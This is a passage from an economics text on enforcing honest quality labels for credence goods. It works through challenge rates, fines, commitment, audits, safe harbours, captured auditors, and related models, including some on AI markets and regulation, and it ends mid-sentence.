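The sessions do provide evidence on two assumptions about how people treat claims and silence. In the 50–100 market, when sellers could only make unverified claims, they announced an average quality of 88, but the true average was 75. When certificates were available but neither seller showed one, buyers in that market inferred that quality was low, as the disclosure theory requires. They bought 69 per cent of the time with accurate certification and 63 per cent with noisy certification, compared with 79 per cent where no certificates existed. In the narrow-range market, where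 even the worst product was worth 80, silence did not reduce purchases in this way.

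## Government challenges to labels

An audit tests sellers before they may use a label. A public authority can instead let every seller use the label, then investigate some of them after the sale by visiting farms, reading records and sending samples to a laboratory.

Suppose the running example has no auditor and the label is free. The authority challenges a share q of labelled products (the challenge rate). A challenge exposes a false label with probability d (the detection rate), and the seller then pays a fine P. Suppose also, for now, that the authority never finds against an honest seller.

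### The deterrence condition

If buyers believe the label, a low seller that uses it gains 60 and expects to pay qdP. It stays honest if

qdP ≥ 60.

With d = 0.8 and P = 300, a challenge costs a low seller 240 on average, so the authority must challenge a quarter of all labels. This is Spence's condition again, with a cost that comes after the sale. Only low sellers pay it, so high sellers keep their full gain of 20.

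Challenges cost little in this example because most labels never face one. If there are 100 sellers and each challenge costs the authority 4, it challenges 12.5 of the 50 honest labels and spends 50. The total gain from trade is 1,950. Keeping the label honest with the audit that passes one low-quality product in ten costs 300, because every labelled seller has to buy an audit.

The detection rate may differ between sellers. *Optimal Policy Response to Food Fraud* (Meerza, Giannakas and Yiannaka, 2021) assumes that more efficient producers are better at escaping detection. It cites a leading juice company that hid pipes in its factory ceiling to carry liquid beet sugar to the production area. Inspectors visited regularly but learned of the fraud only when a disgruntled former employee told them.

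Such sellers would do little harm unless there were many of them. Suppose half the low sellers can cut their detection rate to 0.4. If the authority challenges a quarter of all labels, these sellers expect to pay 30 for lying, so they all lie. A third of all labels are then false, and the price falls to 80, the lowest that high sellers will accept. To deter these sellers as well, the authority would have to challenge half of all labels.

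### Why the authority stops challenging

A challenge rate of a quarter deters low sellers from lying only if they believe the authority will keep to it. If they do and all stay honest, every challenge costs the authority 4 and exposes nobody, so it would rather save the money. Low sellers can foresee this, so the threat stops working. But the authority will not stop challenging altogether, because then every low seller would lie and a challenge would be well worth its cost.

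An authority avoids this problem if it can commit in advance to a rate of challenges. If it instead decides case by case, it challenges only some labels, and the equilibrium is partly honest. Suppose exposing a false label is worth 50 to the authority, including public credit and anything else it values. Two conditions then determine the outcome.

- The authority must be indifferent between challenging a label and leaving it alone. A challenge is worth 50 × 0.8 = 40 if the label is false and nothing if it is true, and it costs 4. One label in ten must therefore be false, which means that one low seller in nine lies. Buyers pay 94 for a labelled product.
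- Low sellers must be indifferent between lying and honesty. A false label now gains them 54, so 240q = 54 and the authority challenges 22.5 per cent of labels.

If more low sellers lied, the authority would challenge every label and lying would stop paying. If fewer did, it would challenge none.

Surprisingly, the authority makes as many challenges here as when it can commit. There are now about 55.6 labels among 100 sellers, and the authority challenges 22.5 per cent of them, which is again 12.5 challenges at a cost of 50. These expose one cheat on average, who pays 300. The 50 high sellers bear the loss, because each receives 6 less for its product. The total gain from trade is still 1,950, because fines and lower prices only transfer money. As with imperfect audits, this total excludes any harm to a buyer who relied on a false label.

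The share of false labels equals the cost of a challenge divided by what the authority expects to gain from challenging a false label, so a larger fine does not reduce it. If the fine rose from 300 to 3,000, the authority would need to challenge only 2.25 per cent of labels to keep low sellers indifferent, but one label in ten would still be false. If a challenge cost 2 instead of 4, one label in twenty would be false.

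Commitment matters most when challenges are expensive. Suppose each one costs 20. An authority that can commit spends 250 and restores trade worth 1,000. Without commitment, the authority would challenge labels only if half of them were false, but sellers of high-quality products leave the market once more than a third are false. So it never challenges any labels, and high-quality products remain off the market.

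### What a cap on fines does

If larger fines can replace challenges, the cheapest policy is a huge fine that the authority almost never has to impose. Baksi and Bose (2007), in *Credence Goods, Efficient Labelling Policies, and Regulatory Enforcement*, observe that with an unlimited fine, no inspections would be needed. They rule out such a fine because social conventions require a penalty to fit the crime. The enforcing agency also may not control the size of the fine. Meerza and colleagues let the government choose the audit rate but take the penalty as given, because other parts of the legal system usually set it.

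A seller's assets also limit the fine it can pay. A low seller that sells one unit for 100 has 80 left after its costs. If it has no other assets, it can pay at most 80, and the authority would have to challenge about 94 per cent of labels to keep all low sellers honest.

The table shows what happens at different fines, with d = 0.8 and a challenge cost of 4.

| Fine (P) | Challenge rate for full honesty, if the authority can commit | Challenge rate without commitment | Low sellers who lie without commitment | Price of a labelled product without commitment |
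|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12.5% | 11.25% | 1 in 9 | 94 |
| 300 | 25% | 22.5% | 1 in 9 | 94 |
| 100 | 75% | 67.5% | 1 in 9 | 94 |
| 60 | Impossible | 100% | 1 in 4 | 88 |
| 50 | Impossible | 100% | 1 in 2 | 80 |
| 40 | Impossible | – | – | High sellers leave |

Full honesty is impossible when the fine P is below 75, even if the authority challenges every label. At P = 60, a low seller certain to be challenged expects to pay only 48. Low sellers therefore lie until the gain from a false label falls to 48, which happens when a quarter of them lie. Commitment makes no difference here, because the authority already finds it worthwhile to challenge every label. Below P = 50, the price would have to fall below 80, so high sellers leave.

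The last row has no fraud because buyers won't pay extra for a label they don't believe. Arguedas and Blanco (2014), in *On Fraud and Certification of Corporate Social Responsibility*, find the same pattern in a model where honest firms can also buy a certificate that is never wrong. When expected fines are low, buyers disbelieve every uncertified claim, so firms gain nothing by cheating and honest firms buy certificates. When expected fines are high, they deter all cheating, so no firm needs a certificate. Fraud occurs only when expected fines are between these levels and buyers partly believe uncertified claims.

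A low count of false labels can therefore mean that enforcement works, or that enforcement is so weak that labels are worthless. Arguedas and Blanco also find that welfare never falls as fines rise, and that a market with some fraud can be better than an honest one in which every good firm must pay for a certificate. In the running example, at a fine of 60, a quarter of low sellers lie and the total gain is 1,750, while at a fine of 40, none lie and the total gain is 1,000.

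A later version, *On fraud and certification of green production* (Arguedas and Blanco, 2025), reports that fraud can become more likely when green goods become cheaper to produce. The running example suggests why. At a fine of 40 and a production cost of 80, high sellers stay out, so there is no label worth faking. If the production cost were 60, high sellers could accept a lower price, and seven in eight low sellers would use the label. Arguedas and Blanco therefore question subsidies for green production that do not come with certification.

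Large fines may also tempt inspectors to take bribes. A seller facing a fine of 300 would pay an inspector almost that much to overlook a false label. Meerza and colleagues find that more monitoring gives dishonest producers and corrupt enforcers more reason to collude.

### Wrongful findings against honest sellers

Let w be the chance that a challenge wrongly finds an honest label false. An honest seller then expects to lose qwP. If w = 0.05, the challenge rate q is 0.25 and the fine P is 300, the expected loss is 3.75, so a high-quality seller keeps 16.25 of its gain of 20.

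Deterrence fixes qP at 60/d, so a high seller's expected loss from wrongful findings is 60w/d, whatever the size of the fine. High sellers stay in the market if this loss is no more than 20, so a challenge must be at least three times as likely to catch a false label as to condemn a true one. Similarly, audits must pass high sellers at least three times as often as low sellers. With d = 0.8, high sellers stay as long as no more than about 27 per cent of challenges to true labels end in wrongful findings.

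The loss falls unevenly on honest sellers. Of the 50, on average 12.5 face a challenge and 0.625 are wrongly fined 300, which is 15 times what a seller earns on the sale. A risk-averse seller might prefer a smaller fine with more frequent challenges, which cost the authority more.

The authority can reduce wrongful findings by demanding stronger evidence, though it then misses more cheats. Suppose that under a loose standard a challenge catches a cheat with probability d = 0.8 and wrongly finds against an honest seller with probability w = 0.1, while under a strict standard d = 0.6 and w = 0.02. The strict standard requires the authority to challenge a third of labels instead of a quarter, which costs about 17 more per 100 sellers. But it cuts each honest seller's expected loss from 7.5 to 2, which saves the 50 honest sellers 275 in total.

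Wrongful findings also change the commitment problem if the authority gets as much credit for them as for correct ones. At w = 0.1, challenging an honest label is worth 5 to such an authority and costs 4, so it challenges every label even when it expects no fraud. This makes its promise to keep challenging credible, but at a fine of 300 every honest seller expects to lose 30, so high sellers leave. A cap on fines would prevent this, because at any fine between 75 and 200, low sellers stay honest and high sellers stay in the market.

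### Shared reputations and the cost of a label

Fraud can persist not only because of the authority's incentives but also because many producers share one label and therefore one reputation (Hamilton and Zilberman, 2006). In Hamilton and Zilberman's model, buyers cannot recognise a green product but correctly anticipate how much fraud there is, so each cheat lowers the premium for everyone. Bonroy, Garapin and colleagues (2015), in *Mislabelling in Collective Labels*, interpret the label as a public good on which producers can free-ride. The more producers share the label, the less each bears of the damage from its own fraud, and with hundreds of producers it bears almost none. Hamilton and Zilberman accordingly find less fraud when barriers to entry keep the number of firms small. They also find that conventional policies against polluting techniques increase fraud and can prevent clean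 production from emerging.

Bonroy, Hamilton and colleagues tested the effect of group size in a laboratory. In each of 20 rounds, participants chose between two neutrally named actions, one of which represented honest production and cost 2. Everyone in a group earned a premium equal to 10 times the share of its members who chose the honest action. In a group of four, a player who switched to the honest action raised the premium by 2.5, more than the cost. In a group of eight, the increase was only 1.25, so players gained by cheating unless something deterred them.

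In some sessions, players who cheated had a 5, 25 or 45 per cent chance of losing their whole payoff for the round. For groups of eight, the theory predicts that everyone will be honest if this chance is at least 37.5 per cent and that everyone will cheat if it is below about 7 per cent. In between, either outcome is stable, because a premium that many honest players have built up is worth protecting. As predicted, cheating was more common in groups of eight than in groups of four, and heavier monitoring reduced it in the larger groups. The participants saw only payoff tables that did not mention labels or inspectors, so the experiment tests these incentives but not any scruples a real producer might have.

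The running example has too many sellers for shared reputation to restrain any of them, but Hamilton and Zilberman's analysis of certification charges still applies. They find that a charge on each certified unit can reduce fraud, because cheats who obtain the certificate must pay it too. Suppose the fine is 60 and the authority challenges every label, so that a quarter of low sellers lie. If the government also charges 6 for each use of the label, only one low seller in nine lies. The price rises by the same 6, from 88 to 94, so honest sellers still earn 8.

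This works only if cheats cannot avoid the charge, but in the market Baksi and Bose study, they can. Many small green and brown firms compete, new firms can enter freely, and buyers differ in how much they dislike the brown product. The government can require a third-party label on green products, require one on brown products, or let firms label their own. Self-labels are free, while third-party labels add a cost per unit. A brown firm can cheat under each rule, by counterfeiting the green label, leaving off the brown one or making a false claim. The government therefore inspects enough supposedly green firms to make cheating unprofitable. Baksi and Bose assume that it can commit to inspecting that many, so no fraud occurs in equilibrium and the rules differ only in what they cost.

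Self-labelling is always better than compulsory third-party labels on brown products. Those labels cost money and make brown products more expensive, so buyers switch to green firms and the government has more firms to inspect.

Third-party labels on green products have two opposing effects. They raise the price of green products and hence a counterfeiter's profit, so each firm needs a higher chance of inspection. They also shrink the green market, so there are fewer firms to inspect. Self-labelling is better unless the second effect outweighs the first by enough to pay for the labels:

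h(m₁ − m₂) > l(1 − s − l/2).

Here h is the cost of inspecting a firm, m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of inspections under self-labelling and third-party labelling, l is the cost of a green label, and s is the brown product's market share when buyers can see quality.

In Baksi and Bose's numerical example, welfare is 5.16 with self-labelling and 5.13 with third-party green labels when an inspection costs 5. When an inspection costs 55, welfare is 4.94 with self-labelling and 4.945 with third-party labels. A green firm's revenue under self-labelling is 200, so third-party labels give higher welfare only when an inspection costs more than a quarter of that revenue, and the difference is then very small.

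The case for self-labelling depends heavily on assuming that counterfeit labels are free and that inspectors need a full investigation to recognise one. If inspectors could look up each label in a public register, they would easily catch counterfeits, and the case for third-party labels would be much stronger. Bonroy and colleagues point out that the disagreement with Hamilton and Zilberman is about whether cheats pay for certification. The cost discourages fraud if cheats must pay it, but if only honest firms pay, it raises the price that cheats can collect in Baksi and Bose's market.

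### Holding the authority to its promise

Baksi and Bose assume that the authority keeps a commitment that is hard to keep in the inspection game. An authority that will face the same sellers for years might keep its commitment in order to protect its reputation. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a sender and a receiver, who can stand for a seller and an inspector. The seller always sees whether the inspector checks, but the inspector learns what the seller did only by checking. The seller thinks the inspector may be a vigilant type that always checks, and the inspector thinks the seller may be a type that never lies.

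The inspector in this model checks when its confidence in the seller is low and checks less as truthful results accumulate. A seller that could lie does so only when it thinks the inspector is unlikely to be vigilant. The more both sides care about the future, the less checking it takes to keep the seller honest. Lukyanov shows that a visible, temporary punishment for lying can have the same effect as ending the relationship. Some fraud still occurs, and an inspector that skips even one check permanently loses its reputation for vigilance, because a vigilant inspector never skips any.

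An authority that plans to challenge a quarter of labels leaves most of them unchallenged, so it needs a reputation for challenging at that rate. With many sellers, it could build this reputation by publishing its figures each year. Suppose that sellers of low-quality products stay honest as long as the authority challenged a quarter of labels the year before, and that after one lapse the market moves permanently to the equilibrium without commitment.

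An authority that values only exposing false labels has no reason to keep this reputation. When sellers are honest, it has nothing to expose and loses 50 a year on challenges, whereas in the equilibrium without commitment its exposures cover its costs. To keep the reputation, it must also value preventing false labels, and it prevents about 5.6 a year. Let z be the value it places on preventing each one, and δ the value of a payoff next year relative to one now. Skipping this year's challenges saves 50, and the authority will still make them if z is at least 9/δ, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. Reputation can therefore solve the problem for a patient authority that cares about honest labels, provided that sellers can see its record. An agency whose budget or prestige depends on successful cases may not meet this condition.

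*Credence attributes* (2010), a discussion paper from Consumer Affairs Victoria, the Australian state's consumer agency, suggests more proactive inspections, fines high enough to make cheating generally unprofitable, and publicity for enforcement results. It presents publicity mainly as a way to damage cheats' reputations and deter others. But the authority's own reputation depends on how often it has checked honest sellers, and publishing only the successful cases would not show this.

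The law could instead require the authority to challenge a fixed share of labels. Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, calculates how often a regulator must audit at random when it relies on reports from a producer with a reason to lie. In the model, an audit always detects a lie, and the liar then loses the gain and pays a fine. If the gain is G and the fine is F, truthful reporting requires an audit probability of at least G/(F + G), or slightly more if the producer must strictly prefer the truth. For a gain of 60 and a fine of 300, the minimum is one in six.

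Making a cheat repay its gain matters a great deal where the law caps fines. In the running example, a cheat keeps its higher price even after exposure. If it also had to repay the 60, the condition for honesty would be qd(P + 60) ≥ 60. A fine of 60 alone is too low for full honesty at any challenge rate, but with repayment, challenging 62.5 per cent of labels would be enough. Like a larger fine, repayment works only on sellers with the money to pay.

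Jaag assumes the legal duty and does not explain how a government would enforce it. He states that without the duty, a regulator that expects truthful reports has no incentive to pay for an audit. A statute can require the regulator to check, but the regulator still has little reason to check carefully, and thoroughness is harder to judge than the number of challenges. If staff who expect to find nothing let the detection rate fall from 0.8 to 0.6, a third of low sellers will lie even though the authority still challenges the required quarter of labels. One possible safeguard is to secretly add products known to be falsely labelled to the cases investigators receive, and count how many they catch.

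## Private audits and government challenges used together

Audits make a false label more expensive to obtain, and government challenges add to the expense of keeping it. Suppose sellers must pass an audit before using the label, and the authority then challenges some of the labels that auditors have granted.

### How the two costs add up

A low seller that passes the audit gains 60 from the label but now expects to pay qdP in fines. It stays away if

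β(60 − qdP) ≤ F, which is the same as F/β + qdP ≥ 60.

The average audit cost of a false label, F/β, and the expected fine on it, qdP, simply add up.

With β = 0.1 and F = 3, fees come to 30 per false label, half of what is needed. Fines have to supply the other 30, so with d = 0.8 and P = 300, the authority must challenge 12.5 per cent of labels, half the rate it would need without the audit.

In this example, adding the audit halves the challenge rate but raises total costs. The 50 high sellers pay 150 for their audits, while the authority saves only 25 on challenges. The total gain from trade is 1,825 with both, compared with 1,950 with challenges alone and 1,700 with only an audit whose fee of 6 is high enough to work without challenges. Adding the audit lowers total costs only if each challenge costs more than 24.

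Combining audits with challenges is more useful when something limits one of them. If the law caps the fine at 60, challenges alone cannot make every label honest. With the audit in place, challenges need to cost a low seller only 30 on average, which the authority can achieve by challenging 62.5 per cent of labels. Challenges can also make up for an audit that is too lenient to work alone at any fee. If the audit passes 40 per cent of low products and costs 10, a low seller spends an average of 25 per label, and the authority can add the remaining 35 by challenging about 15 per cent of labels at a fine of 300.

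### When one check weakens the other

The arithmetic holds only if a low-quality product that passed the audit is as easy to expose as any other. If the auditor and the authority use the same laboratory test, the authority will tend to miss the same defects. If its detection rate for products that passed the audit by mistake is only 0.4, it must challenge 25 per cent of labels, the same share as without the audit.

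Sellers that know the audit will miss their defect cause a similar problem. Such a seller pays 3 for an audit it is sure to pass, and only a challenge rate of nearly 24 per cent would deter it. An audit can replace many challenges only if the two checks rely on different evidence, for example if the auditor visits the farm and the authority tests products from the shelf.

An audit can also make challenges more effective by leaving records that investigators can use. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) includes a similar effect in its model of AI vendors, the businesses that deploy their systems and a regulator, where the chance of detection depends on how auditable a system is. In the running example, records that raised the detection rate from 0.8 to 1 would cut the necessary challenge rate from 12.5 to 10 per cent.

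The outcome is much worse if the authority decides case by case whether to challenge. As before, it finds a challenge worthwhile only if at least one label in ten is false. But even if every low seller applies for an audit, only five of the 50 pass, so one label in eleven is false. A challenge would then cost the authority 4 and be worth only about 3.6, so it never makes one. Since low sellers who pass the audit are never challenged, all low sellers apply.

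The total gain is 1,700, the same as it would be without the authority. With the authority but no audits, it would be 1,950. Sellers spend 300 on audits, which reduces the share of false labels from 10 per cent to 9.

The 12.5 per cent figure therefore depends on a binding commitment. In Jaag's model, the government commits before producers act, and the chance of a check does not depend on what a producer reports. A rule that let the authority skip audited labels because they looked safe would stop the combination from working.

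### What a safe harbour does

Suppose the law removes the fine for any seller that has passed an audit. Every labelled seller has passed one, so no seller faces a fine, and every low seller applies, as with the audit alone. The price of a labelled product falls to about 94.5, and each high seller earns about 11.5 instead of 17.

A safe harbour is easier to justify if challenges sometimes lead to wrongful findings against true labels. If this happens in 5 per cent of challenges to true labels, a high seller in the combined scheme expects to lose about 1.9. Immunity would save it that amount but cost it about 5.5 through the lower price. High sellers would gain from the safe harbour only if the error rate were above about 14.5 per cent.

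Lawmakers may also want to encourage voluntary audits. Suppose the authority challenges a quarter of unaudited labels but gives immunity to sellers who pass an audit. An honest seller without an audit expects to lose 3.75 to wrongful findings, so it will pay 3 for immunity. Low sellers want immunity too, and if buyers cannot tell audited labels from unaudited ones, every low seller applies for an audit and the price falls for everyone.

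If audited products had their own mark, buyers would trust the unaudited label more, because sellers who use it still face fines. Sellers of high-quality products would then do better to keep the unaudited label, and nobody would have a reason to buy the audit.

A partial safe harbour does less damage. If passing the audit halved the fine to 150, the authority could keep low sellers away by challenging 25 per cent of audited labels instead of 12.5 per cent. Another option is to let sellers use the audit in their defence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside assessment of leading AI companies, suggests that audits could give developers legal clarity, possibly as evidence in court. If such evidence made false labels harder to prove, cutting the detection rate to 0.6, the authority would have to challenge one label in six.

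The law could also withdraw protection from sellers that deceived the auditor. This would address a manufacturer that designs its product to cheat the test, but not a low seller that passes by luck. Full immunity is harmless only if the audit deters low sellers without fines, which at β = 0.1 requires a fee of at least 6.

### When sellers can claim quality without a certificate

In many markets, sellers can choose whether to have their claims certified. *Incentives for Voluntary Practices, Fraud, and Certification* (Arguedas and Blanco, 2014) gives a single firm four options. The firm can sell low quality honestly, sell low quality as high, sell high quality without a certificate, or sell high quality with one. Buyers know what high quality costs to produce but not what fraud would cost this firm in fines or boycotts. They trust an uncertified claim to the extent that they think fraud would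 cost the firm more than honest production.

The running example shows a similar pattern. Suppose a certificate that is never wrong costs 10, and the authority challenges every uncertified label at a cost of 4 each. A high seller earns 10 with a certificate, so it sells without one only if uncertified labels sell for at least 90. The table assumes that buyers trust uncertified labels as far as the fine justifies.

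| Fine (P) | What high sellers do | Low sellers that lie | Price of an uncertified product labelled high-quality | Total gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Certify | None | 40 | 1,500 |
| 65 | Label without certifying | 15% | 92 | 1,769 |
| 70 | Label without certifying | 7% | 96 | 1,786 |
| 75 | Label without certifying | None | 100 | 1,800 |

Fraud again occurs only at intermediate fines, here between 62.5 and 75. Higher fines reduce certification because they make uncertified claims more believable.

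Arguedas and Blanco state their results in terms of production and certification costs, but their profit formulas have the same implication for fines. Suppose buyers would pay nothing for low quality and between 0 and 1 for high quality, which costs 0.2 to produce. If buyers think the cost of fraud is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an honest firm will pay up to about 0.13 for a certificate. If the upper limit doubles to 2, the firm will pay only up to about 0.06.

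Arguedas and Blanco also find that fraud occurs under a wider range of conditions when certificates are more expensive. In the running example, a cheaper certificate, costing 5, would narrow the range of fines at which fraud occurs to between 68.75 and 75. Hamilton and Zilberman found the opposite because cheats in their model buy the certificate, while those in Arguedas and Blanco's model do without one. Arguedas and Blanco's preference for subsidising certification rather than production also depends on the certificate never being wrong.

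These results still hold when several firms compete, but fraud becomes less likely as the number of firms grows. A fraudulent firm must charge the same price as an honest one to be believed, but its costs are lower. With many competitors, it would earn more than firms selling certified or openly low-quality products, so those firms would switch to fraud and buyers would stop believing the claim. Hamilton and Zilberman, by contrast, find more fraud in larger markets. Arguedas and Blanco's result depends on every firm facing the same cost of fraud, which is unlikely where some firms are much better at hiding it.

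### Repeat purchase and monitoring

Buyers can punish a seller themselves if someone tells them about a false label. McCluskey (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Organic Foods*, argues that high-quality credence goods need both repeat purchase and third-party monitoring. The argument has four steps:

1. Organic methods cost more and buyers cannot detect them, so a seller that thinks only of today's sale uses conventional methods and claims otherwise.
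2. Repeat purchase alone does not help, because buyers never learn of the false claim.
3. Monitoring alone does not help if each buyer buys once. Exposure comes after the seller has chosen its methods, and the model contains no fine.
4. With both, buyers return until a monitor exposes a false claim. Honesty pays if the expected loss of future profit is at least as large as the cost saved by cheating once.

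Let m be the chance that monitoring catches a false claim, which is the challenge rate times the detection rate in the running example. The condition is

m ≥ (b − e)(1 − δ)/(δ(a − b)),

where a is the price of organic food, b and e are the costs of organic and conventional production, and δ is again the relative value of next period's payoff. With a price of 100, costs of 80 and 20, and δ = 0.9, monitoring must catch a third of false claims. If δ is below 0.75, even perfect monitoring is not enough.

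The third step holds only because an exposed seller pays nothing. A fine of 300 would deter a seller with no repeat customers if monitoring caught a fifth of false claims. McCluskey lists fines, loss of subsidies and prosecution as possible extra penalties. In 1998, for example, Petrou Foods, a San Diego processor of olives and olive oil, pleaded no contest to theft charges for falsely branding its products as organic. It is safer to conclude that a credence good needs monitoring and some penalty, which can be the loss of repeat sales.

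Lost sales may also be a weaker penalty than the fourth step suggests, because McCluskey assumes that an exposed seller earns nothing afterwards. In the running example, the seller could go back to selling unlabelled low-quality products for a profit of 20, the same as it would earn by selling high quality honestly. It would lose nothing from exposure, so no amount of monitoring would keep it honest. If buyers valued high quality at 110, an honest seller would earn 30, and monitoring would have to catch two-thirds of false claims at δ = 0.9.

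The model does not distinguish government monitors from private ones. McCluskey thinks that private groups can punish fraud through publicity and civil lawsuits, but that only the government can prosecute cheats and settle with certainty what "organic" means. Monitoring is also a public good, so each buyer would rather let someone else pay for it.

#### Adding a fine to the organic food model

Zambujal-Oliveira, Silva and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Game Theory Analysis of Third-Party Regulation in Organic Supply Chains*, build on McCluskey's approach and include a fine. They consider monitoring by consumers, by retailers and by a third party. In the third-party version, a monitor exposes a false claim with probability r, and the producer must then sell at the conventional price and pay a penalty. Their incentive condition implies that the penalty must be at least

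(cost saved by cheating)/r − (organic price − conventional price).

The price difference reduces the necessary fine because a seller caught cheating loses its premium, much as if it had to repay its gain.

Their numerical example uses prices of 12 and 8 and production costs of 7 and 4. They report that the penalty must be at least 16 if r is 0.2 and 6 if r is 0.4. These figures mistakenly use the cost of conventional production, 4, as the saving from cheating, which is 3. With a saving of 3, the minimum penalties are 11 and 3.5, and no penalty is necessary once r reaches 0.75. They also derive a condition that r must exceed 1.56, which is impossible for a probability. Their incentive condition does not require this, because a large enough penalty deters cheating at any positive r.

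They also cite a case study of a supermarket that can check its supplier at a cost. The payoffs imply that the supermarket checks about 36 per cent of the time and the supplier delivers organic food about 40 per cent of the time (Zambujal-Oliveira and his co-authors swap the two figures). A private monitor that decides case by case therefore has the same difficulty as a public authority.

### Graded trading cards on eBay

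Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, study 960,029 fixed-price eBay listings of Pokémon cards from 60,386 sellers, collected between June and December 2025. A card's value depends on its condition, which buyers cannot verify from the listing. Sellers can pay a company called Professional Sports Authenticator to grade the card, can grade it themselves for free with a term such as "near mint", or can make no claim. Of the listings, 4 per cent had a company grade of at least 7 out of 10, 33 per cent had a self-grade and 63 per cent had neither.

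In Kido and Ohtsubo's model, lost reputation does the work of a fine. A high-quality card is worth V and a low-quality one nothing. A share π₀ of cards are high-quality, and a card sold without any claim fetches π₀V. A false self-grade brings negative feedback that costs the seller φρ, where ρ is its reputation on a scale from 0 to 1 and φ is the strength of the penalty. Self-grades are honest if

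V < φρ/(1 − π₀).

With the baseline values π₀ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, a seller with a reputation of 0.5 can credibly self-grade cards worth up to about 0.36. The limit rises to about 0.71 for a seller with the highest reputation. Company grading costs 0.2 and never passes a low-quality card. The seller with a reputation of 0.5 does better using it for high-quality cards worth more than about 0.64. That seller's self-grades are only partly credible for cards worth between 0.36 and 0.64.

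The listings broadly fit this pattern. Company grading was more common, and self-grading less common, for valuable cards and among sellers with weaker reputations, though the associations with reputation were small. Kido and Ohtsubo estimate that, among cards that sold, each additional point on their seller reputation score went with a price about 8 per cent higher for self-graded cards, relative to the market price. For company-graded cards the price was about 7 per cent lower, whereas the model predicts no difference. They suggest that reputable sellers of company-graded cards accept smaller margins to sell more.

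The data record what sellers claimed and charged, but not whether their self-grades were true, so they cannot be used to measure how much fraud either mechanism prevents. The model also fixes the price of a card sold without a claim at π₀V, even where all such cards are low-quality. Buyers who understood this would pay nothing for them, so sellers would be more tempted to lie, and the limit for honest self-grading at a reputation of 0.5 would fall from 0.36 to 0.25.

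Trading cards are closer to experience goods than to credence goods because a buyer can examine the card when it arrives and leave feedback, though a skilful counterfeit may be an exception. For a pure credence good, φ would be zero, and no reputation would make a self-grade credible.

A given penalty can support a claim only up to a certain value, and this part of the result carries over. In the running example, challenging a quarter of labels at a fine of 300 deters a low seller from lying for a gain of up to 60. If a false label were worth 90, the audit with a fee of 3 would supply the other 30 needed to deter the lie.

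### Models of AI markets

No published model appears to combine developers' labels, third-party audits and government challenges for frontier AI, though several cover parts of the problem. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) studies AI agents that advertise their abilities to potential users. If these claims are free and unchecked, users cannot rely on them to tell good agents from poor ones, as with the free label in the running example. When providers can choose how reliable to be, none invests in reliability.

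*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* comes closest to combining private and public checks. The regulator it describes acts on evidence, and its policy options include audit rights, incident reporting and liability linked to outcomes. It builds on an argument by Bénabou and Tirole (2010) that visible good conduct can crowd out unseen effort if audiences respond only to what is visible. Similarly, an AI developer might put its effort into whatever an auditor records.

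*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a model provider that sells access to other businesses. Those businesses bear some of the costs of unsafe models, so they will pay more for safer ones. In the paper's analysis, auditing and fines increase investment in safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI, which may slow adoption. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, but the regulator has to fund them.

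A regulator that can observe only a system's outputs may be unable to tell good providers from bad ones. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) studies when such a regulator can deter every non-compliant provider without driving out compliant ones. Suppose, for example, that a test has two possible results, X and Y. One unsafe provider always produces X, another always produces Y, and a safe provider produces each half the time. Whatever the regulator pays or charges for each result, the safe provider's expected payoff is the average of the two unsafe providers' payoffs, so any rule that makes both unsafe providers lose money also makes the safe one lose money.

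The paper's general condition is that the results of non-compliant providers must form a "credal set", which roughly means that any mixture of those results also counts as non-compliant. In the example, a second check can help only if its evidence distinguishes the safe provider from a mixture of the unsafe ones. Repeating the test would do this, because only the safe provider's results would vary from one test to the next.

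All of this takes the auditor's quality as given. Bova and co-authors (2024) model a government that wants to encourage AI auditing but cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. They warn that badly designed rewards can easily prevent a sustainable market for audits from forming.

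## Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor

The auditors discussed so far make only honest mistakes. But an auditor that earns its income from the sellers it examines may also knowingly pass a low-quality product, because a seller whose product fails can hire another auditor. Economists call such an auditor "captured" by the sellers.

### When a lenient pass pays

Let B be the value of the future business that an auditor keeps by passing a low product, x the chance that someone exposes the false pass, and L what the auditor then loses. It passes the product if

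B > xL.

In the running example with both checks, the audit fee is 3. The authority challenges 12.5 per cent of labels and detects a false one with probability 0.8, so the probability x that a false label is exposed is 0.1. Suppose each audit costs the auditor 2, sellers come back every year, and a payoff next year is worth 0.9 of one now. A client's future business is then worth 9. If the auditor loses its licence when exposed, it loses every client, including this one. An auditor with five clients has a one-in-ten chance of losing 45, an expected loss of 4.5. That is less than the 9 it keeps by passing the product, so it passes it. An auditor with 20 clients has an expected loss of 18, so it fails the product. The break-even point is ten clients, which is 1/x. A higher fee doesn't change it, because the value of one client and the value of the whole licence rise in the same proportion.

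One captured auditor is enough to ruin the label, just as one lenient auditor was, because a low seller that is sure to pass pays a fee of 3 and an expected 30 in fines for a label worth 60. Such an auditor may not need any honest clients. If its clients are all low sellers, it would lose them all by reporting honestly, so it has nothing to lose by being lenient.

Some evidence from finance suggests that the prospect of future business sways judgements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

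Buyers of a credence good never discover a false pass, so x depends entirely on someone else checking. If the authority stops challenging audited labels because they seem safe, x falls to zero and every auditor has a reason to be lenient.

### The price of an honest auditor

A seller that will never return can still offer a bribe. With the same government challenges as before, a false label is worth 60 to a low-quality seller, minus 30 in expected fines, so the seller would pay a bribe of up to 30 − F on top of the fee F. A high fee now helps both by leaving the seller less to offer and by giving the auditor more to lose.

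Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, shows when a certifier's concern for its reputation lets it resist capture. Honest certification requires high prices, possibly higher than a monopolist that ignored the future would charge. It also has economies of scale and is a natural monopoly, meaning one certifier can serve the market more cheaply than several. Price competition therefore tends to end with a single certifier.

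The running example produces a similar pattern. Suppose an auditor has some high clients that return every year, and an equal number of low sellers offer it the largest bribe they can afford. If the authority exposes even one false pass, the auditor loses its licence. It refuses the bribes if

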